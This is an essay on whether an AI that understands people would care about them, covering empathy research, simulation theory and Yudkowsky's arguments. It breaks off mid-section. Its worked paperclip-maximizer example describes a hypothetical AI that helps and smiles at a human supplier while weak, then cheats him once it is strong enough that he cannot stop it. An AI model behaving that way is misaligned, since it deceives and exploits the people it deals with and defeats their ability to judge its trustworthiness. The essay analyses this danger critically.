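# Modeling Minds and Caring About Them in Arguments About AI Risk

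## What it means to model a mind and what it means to care

Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the terms "mindreading" and "theory of mind" for working out what another being believes, wants or feels, by whatever method. People do this constantly, and mostly they also care, at least a little, about the people whose minds they read. In the 2000s some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that predicting people and caring about them are separate abilities that evolution happened to join in humans. An AI could then become very good at predicting people while placing no value on what happens to them. Some opponents of this argument expect regard for others to emerge by default in a system that represents itself and others in similar ways. Others think caring needs its own mechanism, which engineers might build, and others hold that nobody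 could fully understand a suffering creature and stay indifferent to it. The dispute is as much about psychology and the philosophy of mind as about computer science, and a fair amount of it is about what the words mean.

Suppose a hospital patient is frightened the night before an operation. The patient blames the anaesthetic, but the real fear is that the bill will ruin the family. A night nurse notices this, and so does a con artist posing as a billing clerk. On this occasion, they are equally good at reading the patient's mind, including what the patient was hiding. The con artist sells the patient a bogus payment plan, and the nurse goes to find someone who can explain the insurance.

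*Affect sharing* is feeling something like what another person feels, or like what one believes they feel. *Concern* is being motivated by another's welfare for its own sake. A person can have either without the other. A nurse with twenty years on the ward may feel nothing like the patient's fear and still go to some trouble to help, while a con artist may feel some of the target's fear and use it to time the pitch. To find out whether the nurse has concern, one would have to ask what the nurse would do if helping brought the nurse no reward, for example if no supervisor were watching and the patient would never know.

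In *These Things Called Empathy*, the social psychologist Batson (2011) gives reasons for distinguishing modeling a mind from caring about it. Researchers have used the word "empathy" to answer two questions: how a person can know what another is thinking and feeling, and what leads a person to respond with care to another's suffering. Batson counts eight psychological states called empathy, and argues that feeling *as* another feels is neither necessary nor sufficient for feeling *for* them. Someone can feel sorry for a friend who has just lost her job without also feeling hurt and afraid; knowing that she feels that way is enough. Sharing the feeling can even reduce concern for the other person. A passenger who catches the nervousness of others on a rough flight and dwells on it will probably feel less for them.

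Seeing someone suffer can make the onlooker feel bad, which psychologists call personal distress. From outside it looks like concern for the sufferer, but it isn't. It does motivate help, but on the evidence Batson reviews, the goal seems to be to end one's own discomfort, so a distressed onlooker who can walk away may do that instead. Batson cites a 1995 study in which parents at high risk of abusing a child more often reported distress at an infant's crying, while parents at low risk reported more sympathy and compassion. These are correlations based on self-reports, so they can't settle what causes what, but they make it hard to treat being upset by suffering as a mild form of caring about it.

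The differences between these states are easy to miss in ordinary life because the states tend to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives the example of a funeral for a friend's child. Within a few minutes, a guest may catch the sadness in the room, imagine how the parents feel, feel sorry for them, and be upset at having to be there.

### Two words with too many meanings

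In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Adam Smith often used the word "sympathy" for coming to feel as another person feels, which is affect sharing. Hume wrote that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another". They used "pity" and "compassion" for feeling sorry about someone's misfortune.

"Empathy" entered English only in 1909, when the psychologist Edward Titchener coined it to translate the German *Einfühlung*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* glosses as "feeling one's way into". The German term came from aesthetics, where it was meant to explain how a spectator can find vitality in an inanimate object. Batson gives the example of a painter imagining what it would be like to be a gnarled, dead tree on a windswept hillside. Theodor Lipps, the philosopher whose term Titchener was translating, applied it to people. He argued that when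 we see an angry face, we have an inner tendency to imitate it, and because we don't notice the imitation, we see the anger as being in the face. The word therefore began in theories of perception and knowledge and did not particularly imply kindness.

Psychologists then defined empathy in two different ways. In 1969, Hogan defined it as an intellectual or imaginative grasp of another's condition. In the same year, Stotland defined it as an emotional reaction to perceiving that someone else has or is about to have an emotion, which is broad enough to include envy and *Schadenfreude*. Batson's own research used "empathy" for the feeling of sorrow or tenderness *for* a person in need, which many other writers call "sympathy". Martin Hoffman, a leading researcher on empathy, described Hume and Smith as thinkers for whom "empathy" was a necessary social bond, though neither could have known the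 word. Batson found no historical or logical basis for preferring one labelling to another, and recommends choosing one and sticking to it.

Yudkowsky uses the terms differently again. In the essay *Humans in Funny Suits*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky uses "empathic inference" to mean predicting another person by configuring one's own brain to imitate theirs, and adds, "You empathize (though perhaps not sympathize)." Empathy in this sense is a method of mindreading, close to what Lipps meant, and a con artist may be very good at it. Yudkowsky uses "sympathy" for the further response of smiling when another person smiles, hurting when they hurt, and being moved to help as a result.

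"Sympathy" covers two things that Batson and other psychologists separate. Hurting when someone else hurts is affect sharing, and being moved to help for that person's sake is concern. Yudkowsky combined them because he had an account of how evolution got from one to the other, but the distinction matters when the argument turns to machines. Proof that an AI feels nothing when a person is in pain would not show that it lacks concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on empathy, a detached recognition that someone is in need might be enough to produce caring even in humans. A mechanism that made an AI register human pain as bad *for itself* would not produce concern either, since the AI might arrange not to see the pain, as Batson's distressed onlooker does. In the AI risk argument, "sympathy" therefore has to stand for the pair, and "affect sharing" and "concern"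 for its parts.

### Simulation theory and its rival

Philosophers had worked out something very like empathic inference in the 1980s, called simulation theory. It holds that people read minds mainly by reusing their own mental machinery to imitate the other person's states. The theory began with two 1986 papers, Robert Gordon's "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal's "Replication and Functionalism". Alvin Goldman became its most prominent defender with a 1989 paper and the 2006 book *Simulating Minds*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), whose current version Gordon co-wrote, introduces the idea with a game of chess. Suppose Ana wants to know what her opponent Ben will do next.

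1. She imagines herself on Ben's side of the board.
2. She forms pretend versions of his beliefs and goals, for instance that her knight is undefended and that he would rather gamble on a win than settle for a draw.
3. She feeds these into her own decision-making, the same machinery that picks her own moves. It runs "off-line", so that it yields a decision but her hand doesn't go out to the piece.
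4. Out comes a pretend decision: take the knight.
5. She attributes that decision to Ben and expects him to take it.

Ana never consults a rule about how people behave. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994) quotes Goldman's account of why this can still work. If two systems start in the same or corresponding states, and the same process drives both, they will finish in the same or corresponding states, and whoever runs the process needn't know how it works. By the same account, simulation can go wrong if the starting states differ. If the knight is bait, and Ana fails to keep her own knowledge of the trap out of the simulation, she will wrongly expect Ben to leave the knight alone. Simulation theorists accept this and predict that people will make such egocentric mistakes.

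Often very little pretending is necessary. In Gordon's 1986 example, a person imagines hearing footsteps from the basement and asks what they would do. Only the footsteps are invented. The person really believes that such a sound would probably mean an intruder, and really feels that an intruder would be awful, and the prediction rests mostly on that belief and feeling. To predict what somebody else would do, the person adjusts for any relevant differences they know about.

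Simulation theorists disagree about Ana's last step. On Goldman's account, she has to look inward, recognize the state she has produced as a certain kind of decision, and then judge that Ben is in the same kind of state. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, rejects this as needlessly elaborate and proposes that the brain starts from a single set of inputs that belongs to nobody in particular. When we see a woman step aside, we assume she did so because there was a puddle, without thinking about what she believed. But when a man absorbed in his phone walks straight into the puddle, the brain marks a difference between what is there for us and what is there for him. Gordon compares this to video compression, in which each frame begins as a copy of the previous one and the system records only the changes. On this version, self and other overlap heavily, but what they share is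 facts about the world and what is threatening or attractive in it. Gordon argues for the overlap on the grounds that it saves effort, which doesn't require wishing anyone well.

Theory-theory is the older view and simulation theory's main rival. Its defenders hold that people read minds by applying a body of knowledge, often tacit, about how minds work. One principle might be that, other things being equal, someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will decide on that action. Ana would then infer Ben's move from this principle and what she knows about his wants and beliefs. She needn't be able to state the principle to use it. Davies compares the knowledge to grammar, which speakers apply to every sentence they hear but mostly can't write down. Theory-theorists disagree about where this knowledge comes from. Some think children build it up from evidence, as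 scientists do, and others think much of it is innate.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two views to two ways of predicting how an airplane will behave in certain weather. One is to work it out from the plane's specifications and the theory of aerodynamics, and the other is to build a model and see what happens. Simulation theory corresponds to the model, except that people don't have to build one because they already have minds. For this reason, Gordon has argued for decades that it is more efficient for a brain to use itself as a stand-in than to store a general theory of systems like itself. This efficiency is only available to a predictor that resembles what it predicts.

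Daniel Dennett thought the contrast between simulating a mind and applying a theory of it might be an illusion. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and wonder what I will do when the wind blows, he objected, what comes to mind depends on my knowledge of physics, so why should pretending to have your beliefs be any different? Heal and Goldman conceded that a person simulating something radically unlike a person needs a theory, but argued that between two similar systems the process itself can guide the simulation. Frank Jackson replied that this still relies on a theory, namely that other people are psychologically similar to oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers, rightly, it seems, that the similarity has to be real but the simulator needn't believe in it, just as a pinch of salt needn't know chemistry to dissolve.

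Many philosophers now accept some mixture of simulation and theory. Goldman (2005), in *Simulation Theory*, describes a person who simulates what they themselves would do, then corrects the answer with background information about how the other person differs. Heal divides the two by subject matter. If you want sushi and believe you can get it by phoning a certain restaurant, I can simulate your decision. But if you have swallowed an unfamiliar drug, I can't work out your state by imagining it, so I need to know what the drug does.

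### What counts as a simulation

This leaves "simulation" fairly loosely defined, and attempts to define it more precisely affect what we should say about machines. On the simplest definition, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in significant respects, such as its content, its role in thought, how it feels or its basis in the brain. If Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and I picture one, my mental image resembles her visual experience, so the definition correctly counts it as a simulation. But resemblance runs both ways, so Lisa's seeing would also be a simulation of my picturing, which is absurd. Goldman fixed this by requiring that the simulating state have resemblance as one of its functions. Mental images plausibly exist in part to resemble seeing, but not the other way around.

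Susan Hurley objected that the repaired definition still doesn't distinguish simulation from theorizing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a character called Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner. Rosanna also pictures a yellow banana, but she produces her image by applying an extremely powerful reasoning mechanism to detailed knowledge of how vision works, without using her visual system. Her image resembles Lisa's experience as closely as mine does, even though she produced it in the way theory-theory describes. Hurley concluded that simulation is essentially *reuse*. Lisa uses a visual mechanism for its primary job, seeing, and I use a mechanism of the same type for a secondary job, producing my image. Rosanna doesn't reuse a visual mechanism, so she isn't simulating Lisa, however accurate her image is.

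Reuse alone isn't enough either, as Goldman pointed out. If I reuse my visual system to picture the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana, I am hardly simulating her. The encyclopedia's working definition therefore requires both that the states resemble each other and that they come from the use and reuse of the same type of mechanism. Heal's worry about any definition of this form involves a mind with two decision-making mechanisms that follow identical logical principles, one for its own decisions and a duplicate that handles only imagined beliefs and desires. Under the combined definition, the duplicate doesn't simulate. Defenders of the definition reply that intuitions about so odd a case are weak, and that a single mechanism is the more economical hypothesis about humans. The case is less odd for software, because a program can copy a component and run the copy separately.

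Rosanna is the closest example in this literature to the AI that Yudkowsky worried about, a mind that models other minds accurately from knowledge alone. The definitions don't imply that a mind which reuses its own machinery to model others is any friendlier. Ana, for example, simulates Ben in order to beat him. The encyclopedia allows that this may be called a kind of empathy, but only "without any implication of sympathy or benevolence". Gordon comes closest to linking the two. He argues that to see something as having a mind at all is to see it as another "I", a possible target for putting oneself in its place, and that this is necessary for the more benevolent sort of empathy. That doesn't make it sufficient, and the encyclopedia's discussion of his argument acknowledges that a creature might predict and explain behaviour with a theory of inner states without ever thinking of them as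 the states of a subject.

### Maximizers and reward models

Two technical terms come up constantly in the AI side of the dispute. An *expected utility maximizer* is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value according to its goals. It gives every possible outcome *o* a number, the utility *U(o)*, estimates how probable each outcome would be if it took action *a*, and chooses the action for which this sum is largest:

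EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Suppose the con artist on the ward were such an agent and valued only dollars. A bogus plan worth $1,000 with a 50 percent chance of success scores 500, and a safer swindle worth $400 with a 90 percent chance scores 360, so the con artist tries the bogus plan. Learning what the patient fears might raise the plan's chance of success to 80 percent and its score to 800. Better mindreading improves the con artist's estimates of *P* but leaves *U* unchanged, so the patient's fear matters only as a fact about what will work. If the patient's welfare were a term in *U*, the same arithmetic would produce behavior closer to the nurse's. Few real systems, human or artificial, fit the formula exactly, and how far the idealization applies to trained neural networks is disputed.

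A *reward model* is a learned part of a brain or an AI that predicts how rewarding a situation will be. In work on language models, the term usually has a narrower meaning, a network trained on human judgements to score a model's answers. An animal needs a reward model in the broader sense because it can find out that a food is good by eating it, but it can't live through every possible situation. A passage in the post *Against empathy-by-default* describes how the brain can treat this as a simple prediction problem, using its past internal states and the rewards that came with them to estimate the reward in states it has never experienced. Planning requires these estimates, because a planner has to judge how good an imagined situation would be before deciding whether to bring it about. A reward model must therefore respond to situations that are only imagined, and some of the situations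 a social animal imagines are happening to somebody else.

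## The argument of 2001 to 2009 that an AI could understand people without sympathy

Yudkowsky developed the case for understanding without sympathy over about nine years, and its first detailed version was about anger. In September 2000 he argued on a mailing list with Michael Lorrey, who thought that an AI built by humans would count as a product of human evolution. Lorrey expected such an AI to understand that it owed its existence to its makers, learn market principles, and help people in exchange for processing power and autonomy. In *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that evolution had shaped the makers, but that what they made wouldn't necessarily behave as they did. Lorrey hadn't explained where his AI's desire for independence would come from.

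### A punch in the nose

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) asked how an AI would respond to a punch, and what it would need in order to react as a person does. A person who is punched in the nose will usually punch back. Adrenaline rises and the hands close into fists before the person has thought about anything.

In Yudkowsky's story, a very young AI notices that a fist has hit its nose and resolves to stand somewhere else next time. An AI that has learned to explain human actions by human thinking infers that the person meant to throw the punch and did so for some larger goal, presumably to damage the AI. Moving aside now seems useless, since the fist would follow. The AI can instead try to block the punch, change the person's decision, or find the motive behind it and keep that motive from arising again. Yudkowsky imagines it sincerely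 asking the attacker to stop valuing the outcome in which AIs get punched in the nose.

This AI has inferred the attacker's state of mind, at least in outline. It isn't angry, and the inference didn't require anger. It also doesn't think of hitting back, because a second punch would seem only to hurt a human, which the AI has no reason to want. Yudkowsky compares hitting back to responding to a fire alarm by changing one's shirt.

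An AI would have to work out even the idea that somebody is against it. Suppose a person who hates technology pulls a gigabyte of memory out of an AI that runs a city's traffic. The AI can see that congestion will get worse, but it can't so easily see that the person was targeting the AI itself rather than the memory or the traffic, because it has no built-in habit of dividing the world into itself and everything else. Yudkowsky suggests that it might get the idea from chess, where whatever one player wants is bad for the other.

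To arrive at retaliation, the AI would then have to reason through several more steps. If it hits back, other people will expect it to do so again and will be less likely to attack. Fewer attacks mean less damage, which lets it keep running the traffic. Yudkowsky calls a policy derived this way a retaliation *logic*, in contrast to the human retaliation *instinct*.

Humans have the instinct to hit back partly because genes can't store abstract knowledge such as "punching back deters attackers", and partly because the instinct evolved long before anybody was clever enough to reason it out. A brain is also slow. By Yudkowsky's figures, it runs at about 200 steps a second and has to prepare its reactions in advance, whereas a processor of 2001 ran two billion steps a second and could work out whether to hit back each time. An AI that rewired itself to have the instinct might act between 0.01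 and 1 percent faster, but it would sometimes hit back when doing so harmed its own goals, so it would almost certainly keep reasoning through each case. It would mostly decide against hitting back, since a crowd that sees an AI punch a human is likely to turn on the AI.

Yudkowsky used retaliation as an example of human social instincts in general, and the same comparison applies to helping. Getting along with others is a sensible subgoal for almost anything that lives among approximate equals, including an AI whose ultimate aim is to build a 200-foot cheesecake or to exterminate humanity. As long as people can hurt the AI or have something it wants, it benefits from not annoying them. But true friends stay loyal even when they no longer benefit. Yudkowsky suspected that this loyalty was also an evolutionary advantage, because people can't foresee which friendships they will need and prefer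 allies who won't desert them. People would need the same loyalty from an AI that had become too strong to need them, but an AI wouldn't develop it merely by working out what serves its goals. It would have to come from programmers or from a history of social evolution like the human one.

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought an AI's lack of human instincts was mostly an advantage, because selfishness is one of them. Human goals revolve around "I" because natural selection worked mainly on individuals, and a mind without that history needn't put itself first or resent its makers. He describes a Friendly AI as seeing the people around it as "moral nodes", with no node at the centre for itself. If someone asked a young Friendly AI about its own welfare, it would answer, "The welfare of what?" Such an AI would have concern for people without any affect sharing. Yudkowsky accepted the idea of an AI that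 cares about people, but not the idea that it would start caring by itself.

### Predicting people by imitating them

*Creating Friendly AI* attributed human misjudgements about AI to automatic assumptions that people evolved to make about other minds. Yudkowsky later explained his view of how people understand each other in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter he drafted in 2006 for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that humans evolved to understand each other "empathically", by putting themselves in each other's shoes, because every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human.

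The method depends on human brains being alike, and the chapter argues that they must be. If an adaptation needs ten genes, each carried by half the population, and the genes vary independently, only one individual in 1,024 has the whole adaptation, which is too few for selection to build on. Complex machinery in a sexually reproducing species therefore has to be nearly universal. For example, people all have the machinery for anger, though some have more of a temper than others.

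People can predict other humans well by imagining what they themselves would do, but they also use this method on minds that aren't human, where it works badly. Yudkowsky's evidence is a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly professed that God could be in several places and attend to several things at once. The subjects then heard stories about God, such as one in which he saves people from drowning. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, they described a God who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors on every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake to a lesser degree. The experiment suggests that people can sincerely believe a mind isn't human and still imagine it as one, though it didn't test whether they expect kindness from computers.

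People sometimes keep making the mistake after it has been pointed out. Yudkowsky imagines a pulp magazine illustrator who has drawn a giant insect carrying off a woman. Told that a giant insect would surely prefer other giant insects, the illustrator replies that once the insect has met human women, it will notice how much softer their skin is and re-engineer its own tastes. Perhaps it could, but an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want to. A common argument about AI has the same form: a machine might start out indifferent to people but would surely come to like them once it knew them.

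In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explained why people depend on this method, which he called empathic inference. People can predict each other without modeling each other neuron by neuron because their brains are similar. If scientists found a system as complicated as a human brain but unlike their own, they would need lifetimes to understand it.

An obvious objection is that we know other people can have different emotions and beliefs from our own. Yudkowsky answers that these are different settings of machinery we all share. Someone facing a religious fanatic can briefly adopt the fanatic's anger and beliefs, and see that they would then attack too. The method fails when the observer lacks the relevant machinery. An alien with no sense of humour could watch a Marx Brothers film and not understand it, and a human would be just as confused by an alien emotion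 that humans don't have.

We hardly notice that we use our own brains to understand other minds. Yudkowsky (2006) gives the example of explaining lightning. A god with thoughts and emotions is enormously more complex than Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, but an angry god seems the simpler explanation because the equations take much longer to explain. People overlook the god's complexity because their brains model thoughts and emotions without conscious effort.

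### From imitation to sympathy

None of this explained why people wince, a question Yudkowsky took up in January 2009 in *Sympathetic Minds*, also on Read the Sequences. The post opens with mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action, such as holding up a finger, and when it sees another perform it. Yudkowsky treated them as part of empathic inference, a role that researchers have since disputed. To predict what another person will do, the brain only has to imitate that person's state and see what follows. Sympathy, he wrote, goes "beyond the realm of prediction into the realm of reinforcement", which means learning from reward and punishment. A sympathetic person finds a friend's smile rewarding and a friend's pain punishing, and so comes to seek more of the smiles and less of the pain.

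Yudkowsky guesses that natural selection first produced sympathy between mothers and children, or between siblings, and then between allies. A mother could have separate urges to feed her child, keep it warm, and so on. If she smiles when the child smiles and winces when it winces, a single urge covers all of these, because what a relative wanted in the ancestral environment usually had something to do with that relative's reproductive success. Among allies, vampire bats help each other in one specific way, by sharing blood, but an animal that feels its friends' pleasure will do them favours of every kind, and one that winces when they wince will avoid making them angry.

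Evolution might instead have given people an abstract desire that their relatives get what they want. Yudkowsky thinks this would have been harder to build, because the brain would have needed a whole definition of "wanting", while sympathy was a short step from the mirroring it already had. Whether evolution took these steps in this order is a separate, empirical question. He also thinks, with some hesitation, that people feel sympathy by default and have to switch it off for enemies.

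This accounts for affect sharing better than for concern. The post doesn't explain what stops people from looking away every time, as Batson's distressed onlooker does.

A program can easily swap one process out of memory and give the space to another, whereas a person who walks into a dark room can't reassign their visual cortex to hearing and switch it back when the lights come on. An AI could therefore predict a human by setting up a separate mind-instance, "maybe with different algorithms", and watching what it does, without forcing its own mind into a human state. Yudkowsky thought that mixing that instance with the AI's own mind would be unnecessary, messy and dangerous.

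To convey how such an AI would regard a person, he asks the reader to imagine being a useful machine with levers, something like a woodsaw. Some levers make the machine produce coins, others might make it fire a bullet, and the operator has to pull them in the right order. Someone could study such a machine for years and get very good at running it without ever wishing it well or hating it.

### The argument in steps

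Put together from these texts, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A human brain is too complex for a person to learn to predict it by building a theory from scratch.
2. Human brains are alike, so one person can predict another by making their own brain imitate the other's.
3. Once brains were doing this, evolution needed only a short step to make the imitated feelings rewarding or painful in themselves, which produced sympathy.
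4. An AI can predict a human by running a separate model, with algorithms unlike its own, and without entering the state it is modeling.
5. Therefore an AI can model people accurately without having sympathy for them.

Premises 1 to 3 are about humans. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, but they explain why it sounds wrong. In the people we know, understanding and sympathy usually go together, and when we imagine an AI that understands us, we imagine it with the same mechanisms that link the two in us. Explaining where the expectation of sympathy comes from doesn't refute it, because people could hold it for bad reasons and still be right about AIs.

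The conclusion depends on premise 4 and on the claim that making a prediction about someone doesn't by itself give the predictor a reason to help them. Yudkowsky treats this claim as too obvious to argue for at length. The examples of the AI with the punched nose and the con artist on the hospital ward both illustrate it.

Premises 1 and 4 seem to be in tension, because if scientists would need lifetimes to work out an alien brain, it is unclear how the AI gets its separate model of ours. The 2009 post is mainly about an AI that already understands intelligence in the abstract, and such an AI could presumably do quickly what would take human scientists lifetimes. A weaker AI, with no theory of humans and no human-like brain to imitate them with, would understand people badly, like the young AI that asks whether the punches are necessary. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions in passing that an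 AI could also learn about people by reading, since it would probably have read archives of the Internet and come across thousands if not millions of hints that humans punch back.

### Where simulation theory comes in

Premise 2 is essentially simulation theory, though it doesn't use the name. In *Against Simulation*, Saxe (2005) argues against the theory and summarizes its stronger forms in words much like Yudkowsky's.

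Yet neither of the two blog posts cites a simulation theorist, and the earlier texts show little sign of drawing on one. The reference list of *Creating Friendly AI* includes evolutionary psychology, research on decision-making and a good deal of science fiction, but the entry closest to simulation theory is a general encyclopedia of the cognitive sciences. The global-risk chapter's passage on understanding people empathically relies on the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides and on cross-cultural studies of emotion. Yudkowsky (2002), *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, lists about a hundred works, including one by Flack and de Waal on the building blocks of morality in monkeys and apes, but none by Gordon, Heal or Goldman.

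Yudkowsky says in that 2002 paper that, while editing it, he came across an article by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou that had already published one of its main ideas, about how concepts draw on perceptual imagery. He gave Barsalou full credit and apologized to any other authors whose ideas he had duplicated without knowing it. He may have duplicated simulation theory in the same way, or he may have picked it up second-hand, but the texts don't settle which.

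His reason for believing it is more extreme than the philosophers'. Gordon argues that using one's own brain as a stand-in is more efficient than storing a theory of minds. Yudkowsky says it is the only way a human could arrive at a good description of another mind. That seems too strong. Few theory-theorists suppose that each person works out psychology from nothing. People learn some of it from others, and if some of the concepts are innate, evolution had a very long time to produce them. A theory about wants and beliefs also needn't describe the brain in any physical detail, just as people can predict when a kettle will boil without tracking its molecules.

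If Yudkowsky was wrong about this and humans read minds mainly by tacit theory, his conclusion would be little affected. At least one species would already be modeling minds without imitating them, which would make premise 4 easier to believe. His explanation of human sympathy would be weakened more, because it depends on evolution having taken a short step from imitation to sympathy, and the imitation would be missing.

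### A worked example

The unsympathetic AI in the 2009 post is a paperclip maximizer, an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the number of paperclips. It isn't yet strong enough to do whatever it wants, so it has to deal with humans to get paperclips. The post illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose the AI buys wire from a human supplier. If it deals honestly and helps the supplier's business, it expects to make 90 paperclips. If it cheats, it gets enough wire for 160, or none if the supplier manages to cut it off. The AI understands the supplier well enough to predict, correctly, that he will find out, feel betrayed and try to stop the deliveries. While the AI is weak, he would succeed half the time, so cheating would yield an average of 0.5 × 160 = 80 paperclips, fewer than the 90 it expects from honesty. The AI therefore helps him, and it may display a smile if that keeps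 him friendly.

Later the AI controls most of the warehouse, and the supplier would succeed in stopping it from cheating only a quarter of the time. Cheating is now worth 0.75 × 160 = 120, so the AI cheats. Its model of the supplier's mind hasn't changed. He would feel just as betrayed as before and try just as hard to stop it.

If the AI also has some concern for the supplier, it counts his welfare as worth *w* paperclips, which it adds if it treats him well and subtracts if it exploits him. The strong AI then treats him well when 90 + *w* is greater than 120 − *w*, that is, when *w* is more than 15.

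| The AI's situation | Value of helping | Value of exploiting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no concern | 90 | 80 | Helps |
| Strong, no concern | 90 | 120 | Exploits |
| Strong, welfare worth ±20 | 110 | 100 | Helps |
| Strong, welfare worth ±10 | 100 | 110 | Exploits |

In the last case the AI cares about the supplier for his own sake but exploits him anyway. If he became completely powerless, exploiting him would bring the full 160 paperclips, and even a welfare term of 20 would no longer protect him, because exploiting him would score 140 and not exploiting him 110. The term would have to be above 35. A little concern may therefore fail to protect people once they depend on it.

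The supplier also can't learn much about *w* from how the AI treats him while it is weak, because at that stage it helps him whether *w* is 0 or 20. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in 2001, between an alliance of near-equals, which any sensible agent will keep up, and a friendship that lasts after it stops being useful.

One might object that the example decides the question in advance by choosing an agent with no feelings. Yudkowsky himself insists on the contrast, writing that "happiness" belongs to reinforcement learning and not to expected utility maximization. But the contrast may be shallower than he suggests. An agent that maximizes its own expected happiness fits the same formula, with happiness in place of paperclips. If other people's smiles are among the things that make it happy, its calculations will give different results from those of an agent that only paperclips make happy.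 The argument depends on what goes into the quantity, and much less on whether anyone calls it utility or happiness.

### From "can" to "probably will"

That an AI *can* lack sympathy is a fairly weak claim. Anyone worried about AI risk needs to know whether it *will*, and the texts and their later summaries differ in how strongly they claim this. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Sympathetic Minds* says that nobody should expect the human form of sympathy to arise in an arbitrary expected-utility-maximizing AI. A later wiki entry by joaolkf, in *Empathic Inference*, goes further and says that AIs won't have human-like motivations at all unless someone explicitly programs them in.

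Yudkowsky gives two arguments for the stronger claim. In the global-risk chapter he imagines a map of all possible minds, with humans in one tiny circle, and remarks that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will be like us, but it is little help in predicting which minds people will actually build, because engineers don't choose designs at random.

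His other argument, from *Creating Friendly AI*, is that human social instincts are complex adaptations with many working parts, which don't appear in source code by accident. This is more persuasive, but it is in tension with the 2009 account, in which sympathy was only a *short step* for a brain that already mirrored others. In the same post, he allows that a significant fraction of evolved alien species might have sympathy, since mirror neurons evolved once and could evolve again. If an AI modeled people by reusing the machinery it uses to represent itself, sympathy might be a short step for the AI too. Yudkowsky's confidence that it wouldn't be depends on the AI keeping its model of humans separate from its model of itself, and premise 4 establishes only that it could.

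In 2001 he wrote a dialogue with an imaginary critic, who objects that people can only build AIs by evolving them, so the AIs will end up with human instincts. He answered, in part, that he didn't plan to evolve one. He had in mind an AI whose programmers wrote and understood its goal system. Later restatements, such as *Human Values Are Contingent* from *If Anyone Builds It*, keep the idea that people use their own brains as templates for other people's, but by then the leading AIs were neural networks trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

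## The argument restated for trained neural networks

The makers of the 2009 paperclip maximizer had, in effect, written down its goal, but nobody does this for a modern AI. Engineers start with a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers that are random at first, and choose a *loss function*, a formula that scores how badly the network did on each example. A language model gets a worse score the less probability it gave to the word that came next. An algorithm called *gradient descent* adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The company then trains the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers. If the model has goals, they are whatever goals this training happened to produce.

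The older picture fits such systems loosely at best, as Yudkowsky accepted. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a 2022 chatroom conversation, he told the blogger Scott Alexander that GPT-2, an early language model, probably pursued goals far less than a human does. A blender can be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. One would start to suspect a goal if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter and got apples from several kitchens.

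Training also cast doubt on the 2009 argument's most important premise, that an AI could keep its model of a person separate from its own mind. A programmer could deliberately build in that separation, but in a trained network it depends on what gradient descent finds. Optimists now had a better argument, too, because developers can reward an AI for treating people well, and perhaps it will come to care about them, as most children do.

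### Raising an AI like a child

Alexander put a version of this to Yudkowsky. He argued that children whose parents punish them for stealing learn some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", and that most end up with at least some real aversion to theft. He asked why we should expect an AI to learn only the second rule.

Yudkowsky answered with an analogy about fur. Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather, but putting a different species in the cold won't make it grow one. Growing fur in response to cold takes more innate machinery than growing it whatever the weather. Similarly, he argued, a decent upbringing works on children because they are born with the parts that can form a conscience.

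Alexander suggested that a conscience might not need special mental equipment. A five-year-old tries both never stealing and stealing only when he thinks he won't get caught. He gets caught anyway, so he settles on "never steal" and keeps that rule when he is older and craftier. Any learner that starts out clumsy might learn a rule in the same way and keep it. Yudkowsky replied that people seem to have innate equipment for thinking about cheating, since they find a certain logic puzzle easier when it is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers. The puzzle is evidence of equipment for spotting cheats, but that isn't a conscience, so Alexander's account of the conscience could still be true.

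Yudkowsky's deeper reason was that evolution had little room to specify a brain. The human genome's 3 billion base pairs come to about 750 megabytes. If 90 percent is junk, and a tenth of the rest describes how to wire a brain, evolution had about 7.5 megabytes to specify an organ with 100 trillion synapses. It also worked through copying errors, so it built new things out of what already existed. As in his 2009 account, sympathy was a small addition to the machinery people already used to predict each other. Gradient descent adjusts a far larger set of numbers and has no such bottleneck. Yudkowsky concluded that nothing anyone puts into the loss function will produce a human.

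That is a good reason to doubt that training will reproduce human kindness in detail, but a weaker reason to think it can't produce some other kind of concern. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* also disputes the idea that human values need so much special machinery. The post draws on *shard theory*, which studies how people's values form and how developers might guide a similar process in AI. It holds that the process isn't very complex and rests on principles not very different from those of deep learning. If that is right, Yudkowsky gives too much weight to the 7.5 megabytes and too little to what a mind learns in its lifetime.

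### Niceness as an accident of human design

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged the hopeful argument in 2022, after first stating it well. The argument is that a young mind may have few ways to do well among other agents that reward it for playing nicely, and that becoming kind may be one of the common ones. Sociopaths haven't taken over the human population, after all. People can often tell who only pretends to care about them, and the pretenders do worse.

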